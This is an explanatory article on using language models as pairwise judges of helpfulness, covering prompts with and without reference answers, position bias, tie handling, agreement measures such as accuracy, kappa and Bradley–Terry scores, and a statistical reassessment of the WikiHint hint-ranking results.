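# Language models as pairwise judges of helpfulness, and how prompts and reference answers change their agreement with human rankings

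## What is a pairwise judge, and what is a reference answer for?

A pairwise judge is a large language model prompted to choose the better of two texts. The texts, called candidates, may be answers to a question, summaries of a document or hints for a quiz. Researchers use such judges because asking people is slow and expensive. To test a judge, they have people rank the same candidates. The judge's accuracy is the share of pairs in which it picks the candidate that people ranked higher.

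Pairwise judging is one form of "LLM-as-a-judge", the use of a large language model (LLM) to evaluate text in any format. Much of the research on LLM-as-a-judge is about related tasks, such as marking a single answer right or wrong, and results from one task may not hold for another.

### One comparison from start to finish

Suppose a quiz contains the question "Which chemical element has the symbol W?" and its makers have two hints to choose from. A researcher who wants a model to choose writes a prompt, which is simply the text the model receives:

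> A reader is trying to answer this question: Which chemical element has the symbol W? Hint 1: Its name comes from the Swedish for "heavy stone". Hint 2: Old-fashioned light bulbs have a filament made of it. Which hint would help the reader more? Reply only with "Hint 1" or "Hint 2".

The model's verdict is just a few words of text. If they are "Hint 2", a short program finds that string and records a win for the light-bulb hint.

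The prompt above is answer-agnostic, meaning that the researcher has left the answer out. The answer-aware version differs by one sentence:

> A reader is trying to answer this question: Which chemical element has the symbol W? The answer is tungsten. Hint 1: Its name comes from the Swedish for "heavy stone". Hint 2: Old-fashioned light bulbs have a filament made of it. Which hint would help the reader more? Reply only with "Hint 1" or "Hint 2".

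The word "tungsten" here is a reference answer, an answer given to the judge as a standard. Mozafari, Gerhold and Jatowt (2025) used a pair of prompts built this way in *WikiHint*, a dataset of 5,000 hints for 1,000 factual questions. They too told the model to choose without explaining its choice.

The prompt in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) lets the model write more. It tells the model to compare two chatbot answers, explain its choice briefly and finish with A, B, or C for a tie. In one of the paper's tests, GPT-3.5 returned a verdict in the wrong format 2.5% of the time, and GPT-4 never did. The WikiHint prompt has no tie option, so a model has to pick one hint even if it rates the two equally.

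All of these prompts are zero-shot, meaning the model gets instructions but no worked examples, and has had no training on the task. A few-shot prompt would add finished comparisons for the model to imitate. Zheng and colleagues tried three such examples and found that the longer prompt made each call four times as expensive. They were also unsure whether the examples would introduce new biases, so they stayed with zero-shot. A model trained on human-ranked hints is not a zero-shot judge, even if it receives the same prompt.

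The light-bulb hint came second, and models sometimes favour a candidate because of where it appears in the prompt, a tendency known as position bias. The usual precaution is an order swap, in which the researcher runs the comparison again with the hints exchanged. If the light-bulb hint wins both times, the verdict stands. If the model picks whichever hint comes second, the researcher has to decide how to score the split. Zheng and colleagues called it a tie, whereas *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) averages the results from the two orders. The choice affects the judge's score. If people clearly preferred the light-bulb hint, averaging gives the judge half a point and the tie rule gives it nothing. If the researcher then drops ties, the pair isn't counted at all.

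### Scoring one text or comparing two

The main alternative to pairwise judging is pointwise judging, in which the model scores or grades one candidate on its own. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) includes a sample prompt in which the model gives its reasoning and then rates a response from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity. You can turn two pointwise scores into a preference by picking the response with the higher score. In listwise judging, the model ranks a set of candidates at once.

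Pairwise judging takes more model calls than pointwise judging, which needs one call per hint. Five hints make ten pairs, or twenty calls if each pair is judged in both orders, and thirty hints make 435 pairs. According to Zheng and colleagues, pairwise judging is more sensitive to small differences, because pointwise judging may give two decent hints the same 7. They also consider it somewhat more stable, because absolute scores are likely to shift more than relative verdicts when the judge model changes. The pairwise verdicts must then be turned into a ranking. Mozafari and colleagues did this with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model that turns wins and losses into a strength score for each candidate.

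The choice between pairwise and pointwise judging often depends on the task. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) describes pairwise judging as central to collecting preferences, and pointwise scoring as the format for tasks that need an absolute mark, such as grading against a rubric or giving feedback to students. *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* (2026) deals with judges that check the steps of an AI agent (a model carrying out a task by itself) while it works. Such a judge sees only one proposed step and has nothing to compare it with.

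### From word overlap to model judges

Before language models could judge outputs, researchers mostly relied on measures such as BLEU, designed for machine translation, and ROUGE, designed for summaries. Both count how many words and phrases an output shares with a reference text. This works tolerably when good outputs tend to look alike, but it fails for open-ended questions, which often have no reference text and on which two excellent answers may share hardly any phrases. Overlap would be an especially poor measure for hints, because comparing them with the word "tungsten" would give both hints above a zero and full marks to one that stated the answer.

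The problem became pressing in 2023 because chatbots had improved in ways that standard tests missed. Zheng and colleagues illustrated this with a multiple-choice question about what happens when the Federal Reserve buys bonds, followed by a request for three examples of how this affects daily life. LLaMA-13B, a base model not trained on conversations, repeated phrases about the money supply. Vicuna-13B, the same model after training on conversations, wrote about interest rates, inflation and jobs. The base model scored respectably on conventional benchmarks, but people often did not want its answers.

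"Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena" introduced two collections of human preferences. MT-Bench has 80 two-turn questions in eight categories, and Chatbot Arena is a website where users put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better reply. Excluding ties, GPT-4's pairwise verdicts on MT-Bench matched those of human experts 85% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 81% of the time. Other groups were trying model judges in the same months, but this paper made the systematic comparison with people, and later work on judges often refers to it.

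Public leaderboards now routinely use models as judges. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes GDPval-AA, a test in which models produce documents, spreadsheets and other files for 220 professional tasks. For each comparison, the firm draws one judge from a panel of three (GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5) and randomly labels two submissions A and B, and the judge picks the one that responds better to the task. The firm then computes ratings with a variant of the Bradley–Terry model. In a related test, AA-Briefcase, it uses a panel partly to limit self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour its own outputs beyond what their quality warrants. In the original GDPval, Epoch AI explains, a human expert in the field sees the task and ranks two unlabelled pieces of work, one by a model and one by a human professional.

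Pairwise verdicts also serve as training data. *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) notes that they can be used directly in methods such as direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected outputs. The judge's errors can then affect how the trained model behaves, which is more serious than an incorrect ranking.

Companies also use model judges to test products before release. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* lists pairwise comparison and reference-based evaluation as methods, and warns that model graders need to be calibrated against human judgment. It gives the example of Descript, a video-editing company that moved from manual grading to model graders, with criteria set by its product team and periodic checks by humans.

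### Helpfulness, correctness and preference

A study can easily measure one of these three things and report another. Both tungsten hints are true, so a judge of correctness would rate them equally. The light bulb hint is probably more helpful, at least to readers who know no Swedish. But quite a few people might like the heavy stone hint more, because it is the more charming fact.

Mozafari and colleagues had crowdworkers write five hints for a question and rank them by how much each would help someone find the correct answer. This is close to what "helpfulness" ought to mean, but each ranking came from the person who wrote the hints and already knew the answer, so it is an informed guess about what would help a reader. The researchers separately examined whether hints do help by having five people attempt 100 questions, first without hints and then with them.

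Studies of chatbots tend to define helpfulness more loosely. The default prompt of Zheng and colleagues has the model weigh helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, and give a single verdict. They acknowledge as a limitation that "helpfulness" in their study combines several dimensions into one measure. Votes in Chatbot Arena are looser still and measure general preference, since users choose by whatever they care about. General preference overlaps with helpfulness, but a user can vote for a wrong answer because it is confident and well formatted, even though it didn't help them.

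Benchmarks for testing pairwise judges also differ in what they mean by a "chosen" response. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) uses eight benchmarks, each made up of prompts with a chosen and a rejected response. In the MT-Bench data, the chosen response is the one human voters preferred, while in JudgeBench it is the one that is objectively correct. In some other sets, GPT-4 chose it, so a high score there measures agreement with GPT-4 rather than with people.

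How often a model agrees with people depends on the task. In *Why Don't You Know?* (2026), a model that graded answers to factual questions matched a human annotator in at least 98% of cases. The guidelines for that task leave little room for taste. For example, an answer that offers "X or Y" when only X is right is incorrect, a rule anyone can apply. 98% is not a reasonable expectation for judging which of two true hints is more useful, because people themselves disagree about that.

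### What a reference answer does for the judge

The same technical step, pasting an answer into the prompt, can do three quite different jobs.

Sometimes the reference is the only correct answer. *Reference-Guided Verdict* (2024) gives the judge a question, one candidate and a reference, and has it return true or false. The human guidelines in *Judging the Judges* (2024) require a candidate to match the reference's meaning but not its wording. If the reference is "December 20", then "December" is wrong, "December 20, in Paris" is right unless the addition is false, and chatty padding does no harm. A reference of this kind should help a judge a good deal, because it supplies knowledge that the judge may lack. It may help even when the judge has the knowledge, by giving it a correct answer to check the candidates against. Zheng and colleagues describe a sum about the price of some books to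 which GPT-4, asked on its own, gave the right total of $280. When shown two candidates that said $115 and $295, it endorsed $295 and changed its own addition to match. For a pairwise judge, though, this kind of reference can only separate a right candidate from a wrong one, and doesn't show which of two right candidates is more helpful.

The reference may instead be one good answer among many. MT-Bench includes a request for a travel blog post about Hawaii. If the reference post dwells on volcanoes and a candidate writes about food, the candidate has made no mistake. The judge should use the reference to gauge how much detail and care a good post contains, not as a checklist of content. That is a subtle distinction for a model, and the wording of the prompt can make it harder. The reference-guided prompt that Zheng and colleagues wrote for mathematics instructs the judge to start by comparing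 both answers with the reference and to correct any mistakes. This makes sense for a math problem, but for a blog post it would encourage the judge to reward resemblance to the reference. The quality of the reference also matters more for open-ended questions. In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) gave small pairwise judges a reference written by another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and cautioned that the method depends on how good that text is and is less reliable for open-ended questions. For some material no suitable reference exists, which is why *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* leaves one dataset out of its reference-based tests.

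When a judge compares hints, the reference is the answer the reader should work out, so a hint should not resemble it. Mozafari and colleagues required that a hint not contain the exact answer. Their reviewers rejected 1,788 of 2,788 submissions overall, and giving the answer away was among the most common reasons. If the reference is "tungsten", a judge that treats it as a model answer and picks the hint closest to it will choose the worst hint.

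A judge has to use a target less directly. If the target is "tungsten", the judge can check that a hint is true of it, which would rule out "It is liquid at room temperature", a description of mercury. It can also consider how many wrong answers the hint rules out. But it then has to estimate how the hint would strike someone who does not know the answer, and knowing the answer could even make that harder. "Heavy stone" looks like a generous clue to someone who knows the answer is tungsten. It is close to useless to most readers, though it nearly gives the word away to a Swedish speaker.

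A target may also help less than a reference that settles correctness because a capable model can usually answer factual quiz questions already, so the additional sentence may add no information. The WikiHint figures are consistent with this, since accuracy rose by less than half a percentage point for the two Llama models that judged without training on the task.

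## How is agreement with human rankings measured?

The simplest measure is accuracy, which is easy to compute if the prompt forces a choice, as WikiHint's does. If the prompt allows ties, the same verdicts can produce very different figures depending on how ties are counted.

### Accuracy with and without ties

Suppose people compare 100 pairs of chatbot answers. They prefer one answer in 75 pairs and call the other 25 ties. On the 75, a judge picks the preferred answer 50 times, picks the other answer 10 times and declares a tie 15 times. On the 25 human ties, it agrees that 10 are ties and picks a winner in the rest. There are two common ways to score this:

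- Accuracy with ties = matching verdicts / all pairs = 60/100 = 60%
- Accuracy without ties = correct choices / pairs that neither side called a tie = 50/60 = 83%

Guessing would score about 33% on the first measure, if the three verdicts are equally common, and 50% on the second. The second measure also leaves out most of the close calls, which are harder to judge.

Excluding ties can make a weak judge look better than it is. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Claude agreed with human votes from Chatbot Arena 87%, 83% and 84% of the time when ties were excluded. Agreement fell to 64%, 54% and 53% when they included ties and pairs where the judge's verdict changed after the answers were swapped. GPT-3.5 and Claude gave many more tied or inconsistent verdicts than GPT-4, and the first set of figures excludes those pairs.

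A judge will also look more accurate if the researcher tests it on lopsided pairs rather than close ones. On MT-Bench, GPT-4's agreement with people rose from about 70% when the two chatbots were closely matched to nearly 100% when one was far better.

### Correcting for chance

Cohen's kappa rescales agreement so that 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

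Chance agreement depends on how often each side gives each verdict. Let a be the share of pairs in which people prefer the candidate shown first, and b the share in which the judge does. Two unrelated sets of verdicts with those shares would agree on ab + (1 − a)(1 − b) of the pairs. If the researcher randomises the order, a is about one half, and chance agreement is one half whatever b is. The formula then becomes:

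kappa = 2 × accuracy − 1

On balanced pairs, a judge with 64% accuracy has a kappa of 0.28, meaning it is 28% of the way from guessing to perfect agreement. This sounds less impressive than 64%, but on such pairs kappa adds no information beyond accuracy and ranks judges in the same order.

Kappa adds information beyond accuracy when the verdicts are lopsided. If people prefer the first candidate in 90 pairs out of 100, a judge that always answers "first" has an accuracy of 90% and a kappa of 0.

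### Turning verdicts into scores

Accuracy and kappa treat each pair separately. To get a ranking of five hints from ten verdicts, researchers often use the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each candidate i a score s_i and assumes that

P(i beats j) = exp(s_i) / (exp(s_i) + exp(s_j))

A candidate's chance of winning depends only on the difference between the two scores. Candidates with equal scores each have a 50% chance, and a lead of 1 point gives a 73% chance. Maximum likelihood estimation finds the scores that make the observed verdicts most probable. When the judge has compared every pair equally often, these scores rank the candidates in the same order as counting their wins would. The scores are more useful than win counts when some candidates have faced more rivals, or stronger ones, than others.

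The procedure fails when the judge is perfectly consistent. *Regularization in Paired Comparison Models via Pseudo-Games and Phantom Players* (Glickman, 2026) gives the example of a player who beats another five times out of five. If the chance of winning one game is p, the probability of that record is p⁵, which is highest at p = 1. No finite gap between the players' scores makes p exactly 1, so the estimated gap is infinite. The same thing happens if one order of the five hints fits all ten verdicts, because widening the gaps always makes the verdicts a little more probable and the scores never settle. The scores are finite only if every possible group of candidates has at least one win and one loss against the candidates outside it.

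One remedy is to add a few imaginary results to the data. Glickman credits every candidate with a fraction of a win and the same fraction of a loss against each rival. With half a win each way, a candidate that won its only comparison gets an estimated 75% chance of winning the next, and one that won all five gets 92%. Another remedy is to give every candidate a win and a loss, each with a small weight, against an imaginary player of fixed strength. *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons* (2022) gets a similar result with Bayesian methods. Plain maximum likelihood in effect assumes that enormous scores are as likely as moderate ones, and a prior that makes enormous scores less likely keeps the estimates finite.

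If a judge's verdicts put all five hints in a consistent order, those verdicts determine the order of the published scores, but the size of the gaps between the scores depends largely on how many imaginary results the researcher added.

### When no order fits

A judge can also be inconsistent in a way that no set of scores can reproduce. Add a third hint to the two for tungsten: "It has the highest melting point of any metal." Imagine a judge that cares about how familiar a hint is, how precisely it identifies the answer and how interesting it is. It might order the hints like this:

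- Familiarity: light bulb, melting point, heavy stone
- Precision: melting point, heavy stone, light bulb
- Interest: heavy stone, light bulb, melting point

If the judge picks the hint that wins on two of the three criteria, it prefers the light bulb to the melting point, the melting point to the heavy stone, and the heavy stone to the light bulb. Each verdict is defensible, but no hint is the best of the three. Circular choices like these are called intransitive. They can also come from position bias, or from noise when two hints are so close that the verdict is nearly arbitrary.

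Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Who can we trust?*, measured how often this happens by counting the groups of three candidates whose verdicts form a cycle. In one of their datasets, with six candidate replies to each conversation, the average rate of cycles was 0.44 when judges compared how engaging the replies were. A judge tossing a coin for each pair would average 0.25, and with six candidates the rate cannot exceed 0.40 if each pair has a single winner. Position bias probably inflated the count, because a judge that favours the first candidate can prefer each member of a pair to the other when it is shown first.

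Their remedy, BT-sigma, extends the Bradley–Terry model to a panel of judges. It divides each score difference by a number that belongs to the judge:

P(judge k prefers i to j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s_i − s_j) / σ_k))

The larger σ_k is, the less the judge's stated probabilities respond to differences in quality, and the less influence that judge has on the final ranking. The method estimates the scores and the σ values together, without any human labels. It needs several judges, because with only one, dividing all the differences by the same number would just rescale the scores. It also needs the probability each judge gives to each verdict, so Qian and colleagues restricted their panel to open-weight models.

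Eight small models compared summaries of 100 news articles, with 16 summaries per article, and the resulting rankings were checked against human scores. Averaging the models' probabilities gave a rank correlation of 0.45, an ordinary Bradley–Terry fit to those probabilities gave 0.49, and BT-sigma gave 0.51, a steady but small gain. Gemma-2-9B, the best of the eight, reached 0.50 on its own with the ordinary fit. BT-sigma is therefore useful mainly when a researcher has no human labels to show that Gemma is the best judge.

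BT-sigma rewards judges for being consistent, even if they are consistently wrong. If most of the panel prefers long answers, the method cannot detect this bias, a limitation Qian and colleagues acknowledge. In *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026) found that the majority of 17 model judges went against the human verdict on about 34% of Chatbot Arena items. Some of that will be disagreement among people, but Ba and colleagues also warn that models with similar training may agree for the same bad reason.

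### Comparing two rankings

Once the judge's verdicts have become scores, a researcher can correlate them with human scores. Pearson correlation measures how closely two sets of numbers, x and y, follow a straight line:

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √(Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²)

Here x̄ and ȳ are the averages. Applying this formula to ranks in place of scores gives Spearman correlation, which is what Qian and colleagues report. It ignores the size of the gaps, and that is an advantage if those gaps depend on imaginary results. Kendall correlation counts pairs instead. If C is the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, D the number they put in opposite orders, and n the number of candidates, then

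tau = (C − D) / (n(n − 1)/2)

All three range from −1, for a reversed order, to 1. When the judge's verdicts form a single order with no ties, tau equals 2 × accuracy − 1, so it matches kappa on balanced pairs. Otherwise, accuracy and correlation can diverge.

In this example, people have ranked five candidates A, B, C, D, E, from best to worst. A judge compares all ten pairs, and the researcher ranks the candidates by their wins. The table shows how different mistakes by the judge affect measured agreement with the human ranking. Its Kendall column uses a common version of tau that adjusts for ties.

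| Pairs the judge gets wrong | Accuracy | Wins for A, B, C, D, E | Spearman | Kendall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 4, 3, 2, 1, 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| C and D | 90% | 4, 3, 1, 2, 0 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| A and E | 90% | 3, 3, 2, 1, 1 | 0.95 | 0.89 |
| A and C, C and E | 80% | 3, 3, 2, 1, 1 | 0.95 | 0.89 |

Preferring the worst candidate (E) to the best (A) gives a higher correlation than confusing the third (C) with the fourth (D), although it seems a much more serious mistake. This is because the judge's other verdicts contradict it. A still beats B, C and D, and E still loses to them, so the mistake only lowers A to B's level and raises E to D's. The Bradley–Terry model gives A and B a score of about 1, C a score of 0, and D and E about −1. These scores put A's chance of beating E at 88%, although the judge preferred E the only time it compared them. Confusing C with D is consistent with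 a slightly different order of the candidates, so the other verdicts don't correct it.

The judge in the last row makes twice as many mistakes as the one in the second row, yet has a higher correlation.

Accuracy and correlation can rank two judges differently, so the choice between them depends on how the verdicts will be used. Someone using individual verdicts as training data should care about accuracy, because the wrong verdict on A and E enters the data without being averaged with others. Someone who wants an overall order may prefer correlation. Someone who only wants the best hint has reason to distrust both measures, since of the three judges that make errors, only the one that confused C and D puts A alone at the top.

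With only five candidates, a single verdict changes the correlation a lot, so the correlation for one question is unreliable. Qian and colleagues compute the correlation separately for each article and then average the results, which is sensible because scores for summaries of different articles aren't comparable.

### How much do people agree?

All of these measures treat the human ranking as correct, but people disagree with each other, so a judge cannot agree with all of them. To estimate how high a judge's score could go, researchers measure agreement between people on the same pairs.

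In the 2023 MT-Bench study, two people agreed with each other on 81% of comparisons and GPT-4 agreed with a person on 85%, excluding ties. With ties included, agreement fell to 63% and 66%. All four figures are for the first turn of each conversation. The people were 58 paid volunteers, mostly graduate students, who compared answers from six chatbots. Zheng and colleagues concluded that GPT-4 matched human preferences as well as people matched each other's, though the models are now long out of date.

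GPT-4 can agree with people more often than they agree with each other, even if it understands their preferences no better than they do, because a judge gains agreement by siding with the majority. Suppose three people vote A, A and B. Only one of the three pairs of people agrees, so agreement among them is one third, while a judge that votes A agrees with two thirds of them. In general, if a share p of people prefers the more popular candidate, two random people agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², while a judge that picks that candidate agrees with a random person with probability p. With a 70–30 split, those figures are 58% and 70%.

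A better ceiling is therefore the score of a hypothetical judge that always votes with the human majority, which Zheng and colleagues put at 81% with ties and 90% without. GPT-4 scored 66% and 85%, so it looks further from parity by this measure, especially when ties count. The ceiling is inflated, however, because each person's own vote counts toward the majority.

When people disagreed with GPT-4, the researchers showed them its explanation. People called it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%, so a fair number of the human preferences used as the standard were not firmly held. The explanations may have pointed out things people had missed, or they may just have been persuasive.

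Agreement between people can be low. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (Bamberger, Saenger and colleagues, 2026), 288 people judged which of two arguments for banning single-use plastics was more persuasive. Each person saw ten pairs from a pool of 50 and had to choose one argument from each. Two people agreed on only 56% of pairs. Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected measure of agreement for groups of raters, was 0.118, very close to 2 × 0.56 − 1 = 0.12. GPT-5-mini judged the same pairs and agreed with the majority on 72% of them.

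The 72% is how often GPT-5-mini matched the majority, while the 56% is how often two participants agreed with each other. If every pair had split people about 67 to 33, two random people would agree 56% of the time, and each person would side with the majority 67% of the time. A judge that matched the majority on 72% of such pairs would agree with a random individual on roughly 57%, about as often as another participant would. GPT-5-mini therefore seems to have done about as well as a typical participant, or slightly better, which is a respectable result but a much smaller advantage than the 16-point gap suggests.

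Bamberger and colleagues also ran a fairer comparison. They left out one person at a time and checked whether the model or that person was closer to the rest of the group. The model was at least as close in 84.1% of cases. Individuals are easy to beat on this test because each judged only ten pairs, so a couple of unusual choices would greatly lower their score. The study also covers only one topic, and the 72% figure comes from 36 of 50 pairs, which is compatible with a true rate from about 58% to 83%.

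### Does high agreement make a judge valid?

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, argue that researchers rely too much on raw agreement when they validate judges. In March and April 2026 they ran 21 models from nine providers on MT-Bench, JudgeBench and RewardBench, collecting about 541,000 judgments. They report that raw agreement was higher than kappa for every judge on every benchmark. The average gap was 38.6 percentage points on MT-Bench, 23.7 on JudgeBench and 10.2 on RewardBench. They recommend reporting kappa as the main measure.

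The recommendation is reasonable, but correcting for chance agreement on balanced verdicts does not fully explain the gap between agreement and kappa on MT-Bench. When there are two equally common verdicts, kappa is lower than agreement by the error rate, so a judge with 90% agreement has a kappa of 0.80. The RewardBench results are close to this. Gemini 3.1 Pro had 95.6% agreement and a kappa of 0.898, where the formula predicts 0.912. On MT-Bench, the same model had 84.9% agreement and a kappa of only 0.511. The predicted kappa would be about 0.70 with two equally common verdicts and about 0.77 with three.

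Ties probably account for roughly half of the 34-point gap between raw agreement and kappa for Gemini, and the correction for chance accounts for the other half. Norman and colleagues leave out pairs that people called ties when they compute raw agreement, but they seem to keep those pairs when they compute kappa. If the three verdicts are equally common, a kappa of 0.511 corresponds to about 67% agreement, close to the 66% that Zheng and colleagues found for GPT-4 with ties included. Norman and colleagues attribute the whole gap to chance. It is therefore better to report kappa and accuracy on the same set of pairs, and to say how ties were handled.

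Their comparison across benchmarks is more convincing. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth by kappa on MT-Bench and twentieth on JudgeBench, while Minimax M2.7 rose from seventeenth to fifth. This is partly because the judges' kappas were close together on MT-Bench, between 0.376 and 0.511, so small differences moved judges many places. On JudgeBench, kappas ranged from 0.271 to 0.875. The benchmarks also test different abilities. MT-Bench tests whether a judge can predict which answer people will prefer, while JudgeBench tests whether it can identify the correct answer. A judge that is good at the first may be poor at spotting an error in a proof.

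Norman and colleagues also distinguish a judge's consistency from its validity. Test–retest reliability measures how often a judge gives the same verdict when given the same prompt again. Qwen 3 8B scored 0.992, the highest of the 16 judges that took this test. It was also the most position-biased of all 21 judges. The share of its verdicts that went to the first position was 19 percentage points away from an even split. A judge that always chose the first candidate would have perfect test–retest reliability but no validity. High reliability is also easy to achieve here because the models' temperature, which controls how random their output is, was set to 0.

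Norman and colleagues recommend that anyone planning to deploy a judge first report kappa, run an order swap, repeat the test at least three times, and use at least two benchmarks, one based on preferences and one on correctness. If test–retest reliability is above 0.95, they also recommend checking that position bias is below 0.10. They don't recommend a separate check for length because its effect was very small in these tests.

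The list omits how well people agree with one another, which is a serious omission for judgments of helpfulness. On the plastics arguments, one person's agreement with another had a kappa of about 0.12, so a judge with that score would agree with people about as well as they agree with each other. The same score would be dismal for a judge marking quiz answers.

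## Does knowing the answer help a model rank hints?

The WikiHint dataset allows a direct test of whether knowing the answer helps a model rank hints. Crowdworkers wrote five hints for each question and ranked them. Mozafari and colleagues took the questions from two existing collections and from ChatGPT, and used 900 for training and 100 (with 500 hints) for testing.

Both of their zero-shot prompts describe the model as an expert evaluator of hints and differ only in the sentence that states the answer.

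Two of the judges were versions of Llama 3.1, an open-weight model from Meta, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. Mozafari and colleagues also fine-tuned both on the training questions. They built a third judge, HintRank, by fine-tuning BERT, an older and much smaller language model that classifies text instead of writing it. HintRank reads the question, the two hints and, in one version, the answer. It outputs 1 to rank the first hint higher and 0 to rank the second higher.

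The table shows accuracy and Pearson correlation with the human ranks, both as percentages. The last row shows convergence, an automatic score for single hints.

| Judge | Trained on WikiHint? | Accuracy without answer | Accuracy with answer | Correlation without answer | Correlation with answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | No | 60.50 | 60.95 | 49.25 | 49.79 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | No | 64.00 | 64.25 | 50.32 | 51.32 |
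| Llama 3.1 8B | Yes | 61.00 | 61.25 | 50.74 | 49.03 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Yes | 64.65 | 65.30 | 51.51 | 52.53 |
| HintRank | Yes | 67.25 | 68.55 | 49.06 | 52.34 |
| Convergence | No | – | 40.80 | – | 36.70 |

Every judge was more accurate with the answer than without it. Mozafari and colleagues concluded that having the answer lets models evaluate hints more effectively. But the accuracy of the two zero-shot judges rose by only 0.45 and 0.25 percentage points, and a test of this size probably can't detect such a small effect.

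### Is the gain larger than the noise?

The 100 test questions make 1,000 pairs of hints. If each judge had seen each pair once, every accuracy would be a multiple of 0.1%. Several, such as 60.95% and 64.25%, are multiples of 0.05% but not of 0.1%. This suggests that the researchers ran every pair in both orders, for 2,000 comparisons. It also fits how they break down HintRank's accuracy, by the rank of the hint in each position. If so, the 8B model got nine more of the 2,000 verdicts right when it was given the answer, and the 70B model got five more.

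The standard error of an accuracy p measured on n independent comparisons is

√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.64 × 0.36/2,000) ≈ 0.011

or about 1.1 percentage points. The real figure is higher because the comparisons aren't independent. The two orders of a pair contain the same hints, and all 20 comparisons for a question share a topic and a human ranker. The usual correction multiplies the standard error by √(1 + (m − 1)ρ), where m is the number of comparisons per question and ρ is the correlation between results on the same question. With m = 20, even a modest ρ of 0.1 raises the standard error to 1.8 points.

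That is the uncertainty in one accuracy figure. The difference between two prompts can be much more certain, because the same model judged the same pairs both times and the difficulty of the pairs largely cancels out. Only the verdicts that changed matter. If b verdicts went from wrong to right when the model saw the answer, and c went from right to wrong, McNemar's test computes

z = (b − c)/√(b + c)

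A z above about 2 is conventionally significant. For the 8B model, b − c is 9. If the answer changed only nine verdicts, all for the better, z is 3 and the evidence is strong. If it changed 209, improving 109 and worsening 100, z is 0.6 and the evidence is negligible. The accuracies are the same in both cases, so a reader needs the number of changed verdicts to tell which one occurred. The 8B model's gain would be significant only if fewer than about 20 of its 2,000 verdicts changed, which seems unlikely after a change to the prompt.

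For the 70B model, the improvement would miss the usual 5% significance threshold however many verdicts the answer changed. The evidence would be strongest if the answer changed only five verdicts and improved them all, but five changes would all go the same way by luck about 6% of the time. More changes with the same net gain would be weaker evidence.

All five judges became more accurate when given the answer, which is some evidence that it helps. But they all judged hints for the same 100 questions, so a few questions on which the answer happened to help could have raised every figure. HintRank gained the most, 1.3 points or 26 verdicts. BERT could plausibly benefit more than Llama because it stores fewer facts. However, the two versions of HintRank came from separate training runs, and two runs can differ by that much by chance.

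The correlations are less consistent. The fine-tuned 8B model got slightly more pairs right when given the answer, but its correlation fell by 1.7 points. No other Llama judge's correlation rose by as much. Accuracy and correlation can move in opposite directions, but the drop may also be noise. With only five hints per question, even an average over 100 questions would have a standard error of roughly 4 points.

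Using a larger model made much more difference than supplying the answer. Without the answer, the 70B model beat the 8B model by 3.5 points, or 70 verdicts, which is 8 to 14 times the effect of the answer. If the two models' mistakes were unrelated, the models would disagree on about 940 comparisons, and z would be 2.3. Allowing for repeated questions would lower z, so the effect of model size isn't certain either, but it is much better supported than the effect of the answer. Adding the answer takes almost no extra work, so there is little reason to leave it out on grounds of accuracy, but these results give no reason to expect it to make up for a weak judge.

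Both Llama models date from 2024, and nobody seems to have repeated the pairwise test with newer ones. A stronger model is more likely to know the answer already, so including it in the prompt should matter even less. Results on a different task, writing hints, are consistent with this. In their paper on *HintEval*, a software toolkit for work on hints, Mozafari, Piryani and colleagues (2025) had four models write hints for WikiHint questions with and without the answer. Having the answer generally improved the hints' automatic scores, but by less for the stronger models.

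### Why does Convergence do worse than guessing?

Mozafari, Jangra and Jatowt (2024), in *TriviaHG*, an earlier dataset of machine-written hints, introduced Convergence to measure how far a hint narrows down the possible answers. It is a form of pointwise judging. A language model first lists plausible answers to the question, and then says for each one whether the hint refers to it. If the model says that the hint doesn't fit the correct answer, the score is 0. Otherwise

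Convergence = 1 − (k − 1)/n

where n is the number of listed answers and k is the number that the hint fits, including the correct one. Suppose the model lists 11 elements for the tungsten question and eight are metals. The hint "It is a metal" scores 1 − 7/11 = 0.36. A hint that fits only tungsten scores 1.

Convergence correlates positively with human ranks, and Mozafari and colleagues found that better-ranked hints have higher Convergence on average. Ties are the most likely reason its pairwise accuracy is still only 40.8%, below the 50% expected from guessing. If two hints have equal scores and the researcher requires a strict winner, the pair counts as an error.

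Convergence must often produce ties, because a list of 11 answers allows only 12 different scores and good hints cluster at the top. (The TriviaHG researchers chose 11 because it gave the closest match to human ratings.) The HintEval paper shows five hints for a question about which musician made the album "Bad". Four score 1, so six of the ten pairs are ties. Even if people agreed with Convergence on the other four pairs, its accuracy on this question would be only 40%.

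If ties earned half a point, accuracy on the whole test set would rise by half the share of tied pairs. Convergence would then pass 50% if more than about 18% of pairs were ties. For example, if it ranks 65% of the untied pairs correctly, then 37% of pairs are ties and its accuracy with half points is 59%, close to that of the untrained 8B judge.

There may also be ties at 0, depending on which model does the scoring. Mozafari and colleagues had GPT-4 write hints after giving it the answer. The hints' average Convergence was 0.48 when Llama 3.1 70B scored them, but only 0.14 when the 8B model did. The smaller model presumably often failed to recognize that a hint fitted the correct answer.

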